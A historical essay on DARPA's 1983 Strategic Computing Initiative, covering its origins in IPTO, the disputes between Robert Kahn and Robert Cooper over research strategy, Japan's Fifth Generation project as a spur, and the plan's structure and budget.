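# DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983: its origins, its goals and Japan's Fifth Generation project

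## Computer research at DARPA before 1983

Strategic Computing was a research programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran from 1983 to 1993. It aimed at machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and DARPA undertook to prove them in three military systems: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the cost at $1 billion on top of what DARPA would otherwise have spent on computers. (The two historians began their book on a DARPA contract and finished it without one.)

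### The agency and its computer office

President Eisenhower created DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit while the American armed services were still arguing over missiles. It was called ARPA until 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name. At first it mostly restrained the services' more far-fetched technical plans, which included an Army base on the Moon, but during the 1960s it began to promote new technology. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers choose projects, pay universities and companies to carry them out, and try to pass whatever works to the armed services or to industry. In 1981 it had 147 staff and a budget of $576 million, or nearly $8 million for each programme manager.

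The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) managed DARPA's computer research. It opened in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work as partners. Licklider funded time-sharing, which lets many people use one large machine at once, and his successors added computer graphics, networks and long-term support for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the money went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with almost no conditions. Allen Newell, a founder of AI who received funding at Carnegie Mellon, said of the 1960s grants, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". At MIT, the largest grant supported Project MAC, a time-sharing project that spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives, according to Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*.

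By later standards the arrangement looks far too cosy. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and returned to MIT some years later to direct the project. Roland and Shiman worry more about the concentration of money, since a few laboratories with similar tastes could set the agenda for a whole field. They also found that even researchers outside the circle tended to think the results worth the expense. Time-sharing, graphics and networking had produced useful results within a decade or so, but AI was slower and therefore the most vulnerable when the rules changed.

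### Milestones and military use

They changed because of the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana thought the Pentagon was out of control and should keep to its own business. In 1970 Congress adopted his amendment to the defence appropriation, which barred the department from research without a direct military application. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had written to comply, and the agency's change of name in 1972 reflected the same focus on defence. Larry Roberts, then head of IPTO, recalled that the office took on more development work so that it would have a mixture it could defend, and that its submissions to Congress about AI focused on possible uses and left out the theory.

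George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who had worked on the first liquid crystal displays, became director in 1975. No DARPA project could begin without an order signed by the director, and some earlier directors had stopped reading the orders before signing them. Heilmeier told an interviewer for DARPA (2007) that he read and commented on every one. He also asked a fixed set of questions about each proposal, which the staff came to call the catechism. Roland and Shiman list six: What are the limits of present practice? Where does the technology stand now? What is new in the idea? How would one measure success? What are the milestones and "mid-term exams"? How will the director know that the work is making progress?

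Thirty years later, Heilmeier himself gave a slightly different version. He began with a request to explain the aim without jargon, then asked how long the work would take and what it would cost. He also asked what difference complete success would make to national security, a question missing from the historians' list. He applied that test in 1975, whichever wording he used then. DARPA still presents the questions to the public as its way of judging proposals, most recently in a video by Shortridge (2024), *The Heilmeier Catechism*.

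AI researchers objected to this. Heilmeier recalled a visitor telling him that a director's job was to get the money to the universities and not to ask for results; in Roland and Shiman's book, a whole delegation tells him so. Both versions come from Heilmeier, who had reason to embellish the story, though Newell's description of the 1960s suggests that he did not invent the attitude. Heilmeier did not end AI funding. He sharply cut research on speech understanding after it missed its targets, but he paid for a simulated Navy command centre and for computers built to run LISP, the language of most AI programs. Licklider, who had returned for a second term at IPTO in 1974, left in 1975. The researchers were not concerned only with their own comfort. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes Les Earnest, who helped to run Stanford's AI laboratory, as saying that "there's no way to schedule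 discoveries".

In the early 1970s IPTO spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied work. By the 1980 budget the shares were 42 and 58 per cent. The total did not grow during Heilmeier's tenure, despite high inflation. The Pentagon keeps separate accounts for the two kinds of work, "research" and "exploratory development", so the shift was a real transfer of money, not just a change in wording.

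### Robert Kahn

Robert Kahn, an IPTO manager, had no trouble with the new regime. He had a doctorate in electrical engineering from Princeton, where Heilmeier had been a fellow student. In 1966 he left a post at MIT for Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and began to work out how computers could exchange data. Most people in his field thought the subject was a dead end, and Kahn had no particular use in mind for it. He says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert Kahn* (2006) that getting computers to work with other computers seemed a good enough reason to pursue it. When ARPA asked for bids in 1968 to link its research sites, he wrote the technical part of the firm's winning proposal. The resulting network, the ARPANET, connected fifteen ARPA sites by 1971.

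Kahn joined ARPA itself in November 1972 to run a programme in manufacturing technology, which Congress cancelled almost at once. He then returned to networks and, with Vinton Cerf, designed TCP/IP, the rules by which separate networks exchange data. The armed forces adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and the internet still runs on it. People who believed that good research finds its uses in time could cite the ARPANET as excellent evidence, because IPTO had built it without any military request. Kahn's work on wireless networks fitted that belief less neatly because the need came first. Ships, aircraft and troops on the move could not plug into a telephone line.

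Kahn became director of IPTO in August 1979 on the condition that its budget would grow. Robert Fossum, who had followed Heilmeier as director of DARPA and did not share his pessimism about AI, agreed. By 1982 the budget had climbed to $82 million. Kahn's argument was partly about the country's researchers. In the 1950s the federal government had paid for about two-thirds of American computer research; by 1979 its share was 15 per cent. Companies had taken up much of the rest, but they did not pay for the long-range work or the graduate students on which he thought the field depended.

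### Three technologies

Kahn also had a technical argument, since he and many of his colleagues thought that chips, computer designs and AI were all close to a rapid advance, and that progress in each would help the next. Denser chips would make it practical to build computers with many processors, and those computers would give AI programs the speed they had always lacked.

Research on chips was the easiest to justify. Manufacturers were moving from about 10,000 transistors on a chip towards 100,000, a stage called very large-scale integration (VLSI), but they lacked good methods for designing such complicated chips. Gallium arsenide, one of the new materials, cost more than silicon and was harder to work with, but it promised chips that were up to six times as fast and more resistant to electromagnetic interference, which mattered to planners who had to consider nuclear attack.

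Computer design had run into a physical limit. Nearly all computers followed a scheme that the mathematician John von Neumann had recommended in the 1940s, in which a single processor fetches a piece of data from memory, performs one operation on it and returns the result before starting the next. Machines were then so slow that von Neumann could ignore the time signals took to travel through the wires. By 1976 the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer, had a theoretical peak of 160 million arithmetic operations a second, and light travels less than two metres in the time available for each one. Designers could shorten the wires by packing the parts together, but then the parts overheated, and making room for cooling lengthened the wires again.

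Parallel processing offered a way round this. Suppose a computer has to add up 64,000 numbers. One processor needs 63,999 additions, one after another. If 64 processors take 1,000 numbers each, they all finish after 999 additions, and 63 more combine the subtotals. The job takes 1,062 steps and runs about sixty times faster. Few problems divide so neatly. If each step needs the result of the step before it, the extra processors stand idle, and even where a problem does divide, somebody has to write a program that divides it. IPTO had learned this from the ILLIAC IV, a parallel machine that it funded and the University of Illinois designed. The ILLIAC IV was the fastest computer in the world until its operators shut it down in 1981, but it was extremely expensive to build and very hard to program. Researchers now hoped for designs that would work with 64 processors and then, without a redesign,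 with 64,000.

In AI, the main attraction was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist by applying many if-then rules. Stanford researchers had built DENDRAL, which analysed chemical compounds, from 1965, and MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, from 1972; PROSPECTOR, from 1974, advised geologists on mineral deposits. A small invented example shows the principle. A mechanic who looks after diesel generators supplies three rules:

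1. If the engine turns but does not start, and the exhaust gives no smoke, then no fuel is reaching the cylinders.
2. If no fuel is reaching the cylinders, and the tank is full, then something is blocking the fuel line.
3. If something is blocking the fuel line, and the filter is more than a year old, then replace the filter.

A soldier with a dead generator types in that the engine turns but does not start, there is no smoke, the tank is full and the filter is two years old. The program compares these facts with the "if" part of every rule. Only rule 1 fits, so the program adds its conclusion, that no fuel is reaching the cylinders, to the list of facts. Rule 2 now fits, and then rule 3, which gives the advice. The program has applied three rules, but a useful system might hold hundreds or thousands, and in a cockpit the facts would change from moment to moment. Engineers therefore measured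 the speed of such systems in rules per second and wanted faster computers to run them.

The weakness in this example is that the program doesn't represent how an engine works, so it would still recommend replacing the filter if someone had filled the tank with water. Fikes and Garvey quote a similar complaint made in 1984 by Bruce Buchanan and Ted Shortliffe, two of MYCIN's builders, that a system made only of uniform rules cannot distinguish a cause from a chance association. To handle uncertainty, MYCIN attached a confidence score between −1 and 1 to its conclusions, but early methods of this kind sometimes gave plainly wrong answers.

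Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, remembers expert systems, language processing and the understanding of speech and images as all "showing great promise" by the early 1980s. Nilsson had helped to build PROSPECTOR, so this is an insider's view, and not everyone in the field shared it. Faster machines could make a good expert system quicker and let it hold more rules, but they gave no particular reason to expect general intelligence. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations a second, against 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> for a computer of the late 1970s. Such estimates are very rough, but if this one is anywhere near right, a computer a thousand times faster would still have been 50 million times slower than the brain.

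Kahn missed, or at least underrated, a fourth development, the personal computer. Apple introduced the Apple II in 1977 and IBM its personal computer in 1981, just as he was planning IPTO's future. Most computer professionals despised these machines. Companies competing to sell them soon spent far more on research and development than the whole of Strategic Computing did, and took computing in directions that DARPA's planners had not considered.

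### Robert Cooper

Robert Cooper succeeded Fossum in July 1981. He was also an electrical engineer who had taught at MIT, but he had spent the 1970s running large projects. He managed high-energy lasers and military space programmes at the Pentagon for three years, directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and then built a commercial satellite network. At Goddard he had backed a parallel computer for processing images from spacecraft. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (1993), he calls the project an eye-opener because the engineers had designed the machine within about a year and a half. Procurement took longer. Cooper approved the machine in 1977, but NASA did not take delivery until May 1983.

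Richard DeLauer, who recruited Cooper, was in charge of research at the Pentagon under the new president, Ronald Reagan, and told him that Reagan meant to double the defence budget in five years. Cooper thought that plenty of good technology existed but that too little of it reached the armed forces, because managers risked their careers if they put something untried into a new aircraft or satellite and it failed. He also noticed that about 80 per cent of NASA's budget went to industry but only about half of DARPA's did, and that most of DARPA's computer money went to universities. He wanted research to produce equipment, and this soon brought him into conflict with Kahn.

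Cooper and Kahn at first agreed about money. Cooper recalled that Congress had struck out increases for basic research in both the 1981 and 1982 budgets, a gloomier picture than the figure of $82 million suggests. Both can be true if IPTO's growth came mainly under exploratory development. Kahn had been pressing for more money since 1979, and his case for a large new effort reached Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan announced a ten-year programme to build computers that reason.

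## Japan's Fifth Generation project and its part in the American decision

### What Japan set out to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation project to the world in October 1981. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, had drawn it up during a preliminary study that began in 1979, according to JIPDEC, the Japanese information-processing centre whose staff later spread the results. Kahn also took over IPTO in 1979, so the two plans developed at the same time.

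The name came from a common way of dividing the history of computers by their components. First-generation machines used vacuum tubes, the second generation used separate transistors, the third used integrated circuits and the fourth used VLSI chips. The Japanese planners expected denser chips too, but by "fifth generation" they mainly meant a change in the work that computers would do. *Aim of the Project*, a statement by the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), calls this work "knowledge information processing" and makes logical inference its central operation. Kazuhiro Fuchi directed ICOT, which MITI set up in 1982 to carry out the research.

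ICOT chose logic programming as the basis for everything else. In an ordinary program the programmer lists the steps that the machine must take, whereas in a logic program the programmer writes down what is true, and the machine looks for a proof. A small invented example about trains shows the difference. The program holds two facts, that a train runs from Tokyo to Nagoya and that another runs from Nagoya to Osaka, and two rules:

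1. You can get from one town to another if a train runs directly between them.
2. You can get from one town to another if a train runs from the first to some third town, and you can get from there to the second.

A user asks whether you can get from Tokyo to Osaka. The machine tries rule 1, looks for a direct train and finds none. It tries rule 2, finds the train to Nagoya, and is left with a smaller question: can you get from Nagoya to Osaka? Rule 1 now answers yes. Each time the machine replaces a question with the conditions of a rule, it makes one logical inference. (The mechanic's program described earlier ran the other way, from the facts towards a conclusion.)

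The program doesn't require the machine to try rule 1 before rule 2. Two processors could try them at the same time, and with hundreds of rules there would be work for hundreds of processors. Robert Kowalski (1984), one of the founders of logic programming, thought the Japanese were right to choose logic programming for this reason, and expected it to help with databases and software specification as well as AI. Even in this example, however, some processors would have to wait, because the second half of rule 2 cannot start until the first half has found Nagoya.

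Moto-oka's committee set a target of between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second. Existing machines managed about 10,000, according to the estimate Kahn used in 1983. ICOT built its parallel inference machines later because its researchers first needed a computer on which to write programs. *The Personal Sequential Inference Machine (PSI)*, by Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues, describes that computer, a single-user machine with a large memory and a processor designed to run one logic programming language.

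Cooper believed that the whole effort came from Japan's need for machine translation, since Japanese companies and officials were always at a disadvantage with Western languages. There is some evidence for this. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) told a translation conference that logic programming was extremely well suited to human language, and named advanced translation as a typical use of the new machines. But he presented it as one use among others, and he had reason to emphasize it to that audience. ICOT's statement of its aim does not mention translation.

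### The results by 1992

After ten years, ICOT finished its prototype in 1992 and declared it "ready to challenge new and larger knowledge processing applications". The institute had built the machine and its software, but the large applications that were supposed to justify them did not yet exist. In April 1993, JIPDEC began a two-year effort to get others to adopt the technology.

The IC2 Institute at the University of Texas puts the Fifth Generation project's total spending at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. DARPA spent more than twice as much on Strategic Computing, which few Americans who worried about Japan in 1983 would have expected.

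Jack Schwartz, a New York mathematician who later ran DARPA's computer office, called the Japanese effort "a foolish project misconceived from the beginning" in 1987, five years before it ended. Participants have judged it more kindly, though hardly as a triumph. In *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, a retrospective subtitled "the hard-won lessons of the Fifth Generation Computer project", Ueda (2018) calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis". He argues that building a large parallel inference machine meant developing a new kind of general-purpose computing, so the project cannot be judged as AI alone. This seems fair, but the word "hypothesis" suggests that ICOT could have dropped logic programming, and it had designed its processors around it from the start.

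Roland and Shiman credit the Fifth Generation project with strengthening computing in Japan, but they also report that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. Japan never overtook the United States, as Americans had feared it would. Nobody could have known this in 1983, and the alarm has to be judged on the information available then.

### The American alarm

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist behind DENDRAL. He visited Japan and then wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI. They argued that Americans had invented artificial intelligence and that the Japanese were about to take it over, as they had other American inventions. In June 1983 Feigenbaum told a committee of the House of Representatives that reasoning machines were inevitable, "the manifest destiny of computing".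 He recommended DARPA, which he compared to Japan's MITI, as one of the bodies that could respond.

Feigenbaum had a stake in the matter. IPTO had funded his research for years, and he had helped found two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, that sold expert systems and later won Strategic Computing contracts. Other computer scientists called him Chicken Little. But there was other evidence for his view of Japan's intentions. MITI had said publicly that it meant to build a new kind of computer, and Kahn reached much the same conclusion as Feigenbaum in his first draft plan, of September 1982. Kahn noted that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and inferred that it wanted to lead the world in computers by the 1990s. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

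It was much less clear whether Japan could succeed. Those who thought it could usually pointed to memory chips, in which Japanese companies had overtaken American ones within about a decade. Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, added cars, and told Cooper at a hearing in April 1983 that there was "every indication" the same would happen in computers. But memory chips were an established product, and their makers competed on cost, yield and reliability, at which Japanese manufacturers excelled. Nobody yet knew how to build a machine that reasoned well. The United States was also ahead of Japan in almost every part of computer research at the time.

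Michael Dertouzos, director of the MIT computer laboratory that had grown out of Project MAC, had a better argument. He thought the Japanese would get American ideas to market first, not that they would outdo American researchers, and he believed they had modelled their project on MIT's work on parallel machines. There was some support for this, since Japanese researchers were taking up data flow, an American design for parallel computers that nobody in the United States had yet tried in practice. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled. He wrote to the heads of computer companies, went to see the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and began to work with Cooper and Kahn.

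The weak point in Dertouzos's case was that the Japanese project centred on logic programming, which had developed mainly in Europe, while most American AI researchers used LISP. If Japan was copying, it was not copying mainstream American AI. Cooper and Kahn both visited Japan and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. National preference may have influenced that judgment a little. Kahn's draft of May 1983 nevertheless included logic machines, with a goal of 100 million inferences per second by 1990, the bottom of the Japanese range. He evidently thought the approach was promising enough for DARPA to do some work on it.

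Americans also feared that if Japanese firms drove American chip makers out of business, as they had driven out television makers, the Pentagon might have to buy parts for its weapons from Japan. Japan was an ally, but military planners dislike depending on foreign suppliers. The worry was reasonable, and the Pentagon had acted on it before the Fifth Generation announcement. In 1979 it started a programme in very high speed integrated circuits with six large contractors, and by 1981 it expected to spend $320.5 million on it over six years. Gene Strull of Westinghouse, one of the six, said that no American weapon then had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games. His remark somewhat weakens the case against Japan, because many of the chips in those games were American, which meant the armed forces were failing to use what American industry could already make.

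The defence argument for AI was weaker. No weapon depended on a reasoning machine, and none would for years. In the summer of 1981 a Defense Science Board study, chaired by George Heilmeier, ranked seventeen technologies by how much they could improve American weapons. High-speed chips came first, machine intelligence eighth and supercomputers ninth. The economic argument for AI was easier to make, but it rested almost entirely on forecasts of markets that did not yet exist.

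### Other remedies

Even someone who accepted all this might have doubted that DARPA should pay. Battista did not. He complained that the Reagan administration in general, and DARPA in particular, seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and urged Cooper to spend "a substantially higher" sum than the $50 million requested for the first year. It is unusual for an agency head to hear from Congress that he has asked for too little. (The advice had no visible effect on the first year, for which DARPA's plan in October still showed $50 million.)

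Industry was already organising its own response. Early in 1982, partly because of Dertouzos's letters, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, Florida. They agreed to form a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). A firm paid $150,000 to join, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then chose which research to support. MCC kept the patents, and for three years only the firms that had paid for a project could use its results. Its four programmes covered software, computer design, chip packaging, and computer-aided design and manufacture. Three of them overlapped with DARPA's plans. MCC opened in September 1983 with nineteen members and spent about $300 million over the next eight years.

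IBM and AT&T did not join MCC. Both had recently faced antitrust cases, and cooperation among competitors looked risky until Congress reduced the possible damages in 1984. Some of MCC's founding companies also did not want government money or the paperwork attached to it. This may explain why Cooper, who toured the industry with Kahn in these same months, complained that companies "had no vision". Roland and Shiman find his complaint hard to reconcile with what the companies were doing. In addition to the companies' work on MCC, some forty firms had set up a separate cooperative in 1982 to pay for basic research on semiconductors at universities.

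MCC therefore weakens the claim that only the government could have responded to Japan. It does less to weaken Kahn's complaint that companies neglected long-range work and graduate students, because MCC was not designed to train students.

The British government set up a committee in 1982 under John Alvey of British Telecom. The Alvey programme followed in 1983 and spent about £350 million over five years, some £150 million of it from industry. It covered chips, software, expert systems and how people use computers. The programme shows that a government could respond to Japan without involving three armed services, though British officials had no equivalent of DARPA to turn to. *A new generation in computing* (1983), a DARPA article published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in November 1983, surveyed fifth-generation research in the United States, Japan, Britain and the rest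 of Europe as a single field.

### Did Japan cause Strategic Computing?

The timing suggests that the Fifth Generation project influenced the American decision. Cooper heard from Kahn and from Tokyo in the same autumn. In his draft of September 1982, Kahn gave competition with Japan as the reason for spending so much. He also mentioned the use of computers in recent fighting in the Middle East and the Falkland Islands, but did not pursue the point. The Japanese project particularly worried Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon. Paul Losleben, who managed chip research at DARPA, told Roland and Shiman in 1994 that the official line was wrong and that without the Fifth Generation project "Strategic Computing would never have happened".

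Kahn had been pressing for money for two years before he could cite a Japanese programme, and his technical case did not depend on one. DARPA did not act as if it faced an emergency, either. Two years passed between the Japanese announcement and the finished American plan, and Cooper spent much of that time sounding out researchers, companies and members of Congress.

Cooper was frank about how he used Japan. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians, and he said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with senators and representatives. He also said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it. He returned convinced that the threat was small but continued to describe it as large.

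The foreign rival used to justify the programme also changed with the audience. In Kahn's draft of May 1983, which was meant to win over the Pentagon, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the reason for haste, although the draft still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". In June, Cooper appeared again before a House committee whose hearings were about Japanese technology. Computer scientists heard first about money for research, then about Japan.

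The plan that DARPA published on 28 October 1983 is less explicit about Japan. Its executive summary and first three chapters, which set out the military need and the technical opportunity, name neither Japan nor the Soviet Union. They mention defence against "massed forces", which in 1983 almost certainly meant Soviet forces, but the allusions to Japan are less clear. The plan promises "enormous new commercial markets" if the United States "aggressively competes", without naming the competitor. Its subtitle, "New-Generation Computing Technology", nearly matches the name of Fuchi's institute, and readers in Washington would very likely have noticed the resemblance.

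Nearly everything known about what Cooper and Kahn privately thought comes from interviews they gave between 1993 and 1995. For their low opinion of the Japanese effort, Roland and Shiman cite only such interviews, with Cooper, Kahn and their colleague Stephen Squires. By the time of these interviews, the Fifth Generation project had ended without the success Americans had feared, so it was easy to claim to have seen its weaknesses from the start. Cooper's admission that he exploited the threat is more believable because it reflects less well on him, but he also made it years later, in 1994.

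Squires, who headed DARPA's computer office when it hired the two historians, wanted them to work mainly from interviews and tell the story as he and his colleagues saw it. The historians insisted on using documents. A later head of the office, Howard Frank, decided that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that an unfavourable one would help DARPA's enemies. He cancelled the contract, relented, and then withdrew support again. DARPA never gave the historians the full access to records it had promised. Many files had disappeared in an office move, and some of the best documents turned up in the attics and garages of former staff. The historians found no sign of a cover-up, but they did find people who could not see why anyone would want the papers.

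The programme's documents are also imperfect evidence. At one meeting, veterans of the programme dismissed a document because its writers had "cooked" it to please Congress. When the historians asked them to name any Strategic Computing document that could be taken at face value, they could not think of one. Kahn's 1982 draft therefore shows that he thought Japan was a good argument for funding, but not how much he feared it. Battista's words at the April hearing are stronger evidence, because he was not asking for anything on DARPA's behalf and the transcript dates from the time.

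Roland and Shiman decline to guess whether the programme would have existed without Japan. They list the Japanese project as one of four causes, along with Kahn's technical ideas, Reagan's defence budget and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. Losleben's claim goes further than the evidence. Kahn would surely have asked for money anyway, and the Pentagon, with its budget growing so fast, might well have given him some. It is harder to imagine that, without the Japanese announcement, a congressional aide would have pressed DARPA to ask for more than $50 million to start a programme it had not finished planning.

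## How Kahn's research proposal became Cooper's ten-year plan

Kahn wanted more money for research and did not want to say in advance what the armed forces would get for it. Cooper thought Congress would never pay on those terms. They argued about this from the autumn of 1981 to the autumn of 1983, and the plan DARPA published reflects both positions.

### Technology push and application pull

Kahn believed in technology push, the idea that if research is funded on its merits, uses will follow. Cooper preferred application pull, which meant choosing a demanding product, setting a date for it, and funding the research it needed.

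Kahn liked to compare his programme to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, the two army officers whom President Jefferson sent across North America in 1804. They couldn't have said in advance what they would find, since finding out was the reason for going, and they chose each stretch of the route based on what they had found so far. Kahn thought research on machine intelligence worked the same way, because early successes suggest new directions and failures rule out some that had looked good. He and his colleagues thought Cooper wanted to run the programme as NASA had run the Moon landings, where engineers mostly applied techniques they already knew.

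The comparison with Lewis and Clark supports Kahn less than it seems to. Jefferson had told them to look for a water route to the Pacific, and anyone could tell whether they had reached the ocean. It was much harder to say when DARPA would have achieved "machine intelligence", or how a manager should distinguish slow progress from a dead end.

Cooper asked how anyone would measure success, and how DARPA could know whether to request $600 million or $700 million. These questions were close to Heilmeier's, and were reasonable for a public agency to answer. When Cooper privately tried out the idea on members of Congress and their aides, they liked it but told him to come back with something clear and hard-hitting. There were also reasons for pull that had nothing to do with Congress. The 1983 plan argues that applications would test new methods at a realistic scale, because a method that works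 on a laboratory model may behave differently in a full-sized system. A researcher with no product to build can also keep choosing easier problems.

Push suited the researchers well. Allen Newell said of the leading AI laboratories, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves." After a DARPA meeting in Monterey, California, in April 1980, Michael Dertouzos wrote his MIT colleagues a sixteen-page guide to the agency's budgets and current interests. He attached a hand-drawn dinner seating plan that marked every guest who had an MIT connection.

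It is unclear how far Cooper believed in pull as a way of doing research. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* suggests that he knew the work was uncertain and thought such promises were necessary to get a larger budget. Roland and Shiman say at one point that Cooper and Kahn disagreed only about how to sell the programme, but elsewhere they treat the two approaches as incompatible. The disagreement was probably about selling at first and became one about method after the promises were published.

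### Kahn's two drafts

Kahn's draft of September 1982 proposed six years of research on chips, supercomputers and AI. Spending would start at $15 or $30 million in the first year and reach $225 million in the last, for a total of $648 to $730 million on top of DARPA's existing computer budget. The draft justified each field separately and did not yet make one depend on another.

Cooper had been pressing for applications, so Kahn adopted the word. He put AI under the heading "generic applications", which covered sixteen general abilities that many users might want. He sorted them by how ready they were. Work on simple questions in ordinary English would start first, speech about a year later, and the interpretation of images last. He called products for particular users, such as a pilot's assistant, "specific applications", and he expected only one or two of them to get very far in six years.

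The second draft, "Strategic Computing and Survivability", conceded much more. Roland and Shiman date it to May 1983, but Stanford's archive catalogues a version, *DARPA Program in Strategic Computing and Survivability* (1983), under April. That version is in a folder of Edward Feigenbaum's papers from a DARPA contractors' meeting in Monterey, so some of the researchers who hoped for the money may have seen it very early. The programme would now run for ten years in two phases, with $689 million for the first alone. The second would produce a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and a driverless underwater vehicle. "Survivability" referred to electronics that could withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which gave gallium arsenide chips a military justification. Universities would receive only 25 to 30 per cent of the money and industry most of the rest. Kahn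 even called the plan "an engineering development program".

He had not given up, though. Applications received $130.5 million, about 19 per cent of the first phase's funding. He also set dates for faster computers but not for the final goals in AI, such as the number of spoken words a machine should understand. This distinction was sensible because computer designers could project from a record of steady improvement that AI researchers lacked.

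### Conway's rewrite

Cooper still thought the draft explained how DARPA could advance computing but not how the armed forces would use the results. In August 1983 Lynn Conway joined IPTO from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. She and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology had written the standard textbook on designing VLSI chips. She had also taught a course at MIT in which students sent off their designs electronically and received working chips within weeks. Mead had the original idea, but Conway had turned it into something other people could use, and Cooper hoped she would do the same for Kahn's ideas.

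In September Kahn went into hospital for a planned operation, and Cooper told Conway to produce a document he could sell to Congress. She took this as permission to start again from scratch. With a small team, mostly from IPTO, she moved to the offices of BDM, a contractor in McLean, Virginia, and rewrote the plan there. BDM was preparing a bid to provide support services for the same programme, and later got the work.

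Kahn came back to a nearly finished text, which he found "punchy" and "inflammatory". It still lacked the dates that Cooper wanted, which Conway did not have the expertise to supply. Kahn agreed to collect forecasts from specialists around the country, on condition that the plan named no author. Roland and Shiman think he was too embarrassed to claim the plan and too jealous to let Conway have the credit. Conway was prouder of it and had many copies bound in hardcover.

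### The pyramid

The plan's main diagram is a pyramid with six levels. The table lists them from top to bottom, using the driverless land vehicle, which had replaced the underwater one, as an example.

| Level | Contents | What the vehicle needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | A broad base of machine intelligence technology | |
| Military applications | Driverless vehicle, pilot's associate, battle management system | A machine that can cross country, look around and report |
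| Intelligent functions | Vision, speech, natural language, expert systems | Vision to find roads and obstacles; an expert system to plan the route |
| Computer design | Parallel machines for signals, for symbols and for general use | Enough speed to interpret images while the vehicle is moving |
| Microelectronics | Silicon and gallium arsenide chips | Circuits small enough, and sparing enough of power, to fit on board |
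| Infrastructure | Networks, research computers, chip-making services, design tools | Equipment for the people developing all the rest |

The three levels between the applications and the infrastructure made up the technology base. Kahn read the diagram from the bottom up. In his view, better chips and computers would make machine vision possible, and then one could see what the Army might do with it. In the final plan, the applications instead came first and set the requirements for the intelligent functions, which set the requirements for computer design, which in turn set the requirements for chips and infrastructure.

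The direction matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose vision research makes slow progress while speech research does well. A manager who reads upwards moves money from vision to speech and later looks for a military use for speech, but one who reads downwards has to put more money into vision because the Army is waiting for its vehicle.

Even so, the applications pulled the research less strongly than the plan suggested. DARPA chose them partly to involve all three armed services, and wrote in the plan that it might return to an underwater vehicle or switch from naval to land battles. If DARPA could replace one application with another so easily, the applications were not really determining the research. Kahn's aim, a broad base of technology, also remained above the applications, at the top of the pyramid.

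### The billion dollars

The budget also supports this. The plan requested $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. Of that $295 million, applications would receive $48 million, or 16 per cent, a smaller share than in Kahn's spring draft. The technology base would receive $159 million, infrastructure $79 million and programme support $9 million. Spending on applications was due to grow quickly only in the late 1980s.

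For 1987 and 1988 the plan says only "TBD", to be determined. Its summary puts the first five years at about $600 million, which leaves roughly $305 million for those two. (The digitised text of the management chapter has $500 million, probably an error, because spending would then have dropped to about $100 million a year just as it was supposed to approach its peak.)

The management chapter does not give a ten-year total. It estimates the peak annual cost by counting people. DARPA would need about ten groups working on technology and another five to ten on applications, each with at least 100 professionals, at a cost of nearly $150 million a year. That works out at $75,000 to $100,000 per professional. If spending had stayed at $150 million a year throughout the second five years, the programme would have cost $1.35 billion, but the plan expected a rapid decline after about 1990. A reader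 could have guessed a total of around a billion dollars, but DARPA did not request that amount.

The billion-dollar figure was calculated after the programme ended. The two historians never found an account of the programme's cost, so in 1998 Roland requested one under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon sent two undated lists that add up to $1,000,417,775.68. The total is less precise than it looks, because it is unclear from the lists whether the money was spent or only committed. Secret funds also passed through the programme's budget, although a former DARPA official estimated that about as much flowed in as out.

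### Selling the plan

Computer scientists were the easiest audience to win over, because DARPA was offering new money and did not propose to cut existing grants. The trade press called the programme "remarkably ambitious", but few people seemed worried that a failure might damage the reputation of the whole field. Computer scientists worried more that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon would get everything. Cooper promised open competition for contracts, but the plan made an exception for the most advanced ideas in AI, for which DARPA would consult leading figures in the field and then choose. The favoured laboratories were strongest in these areas.

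The programme took no money from anyone else's budget, which helped it in the Pentagon. Generals and admirals were unlikely to care much about parallel processing, but each service could see a use for at least one of the three applications. Congress, which had heard a good deal about Japan, approved the programme in the defence appropriation that Reagan signed on 8 December 1983.

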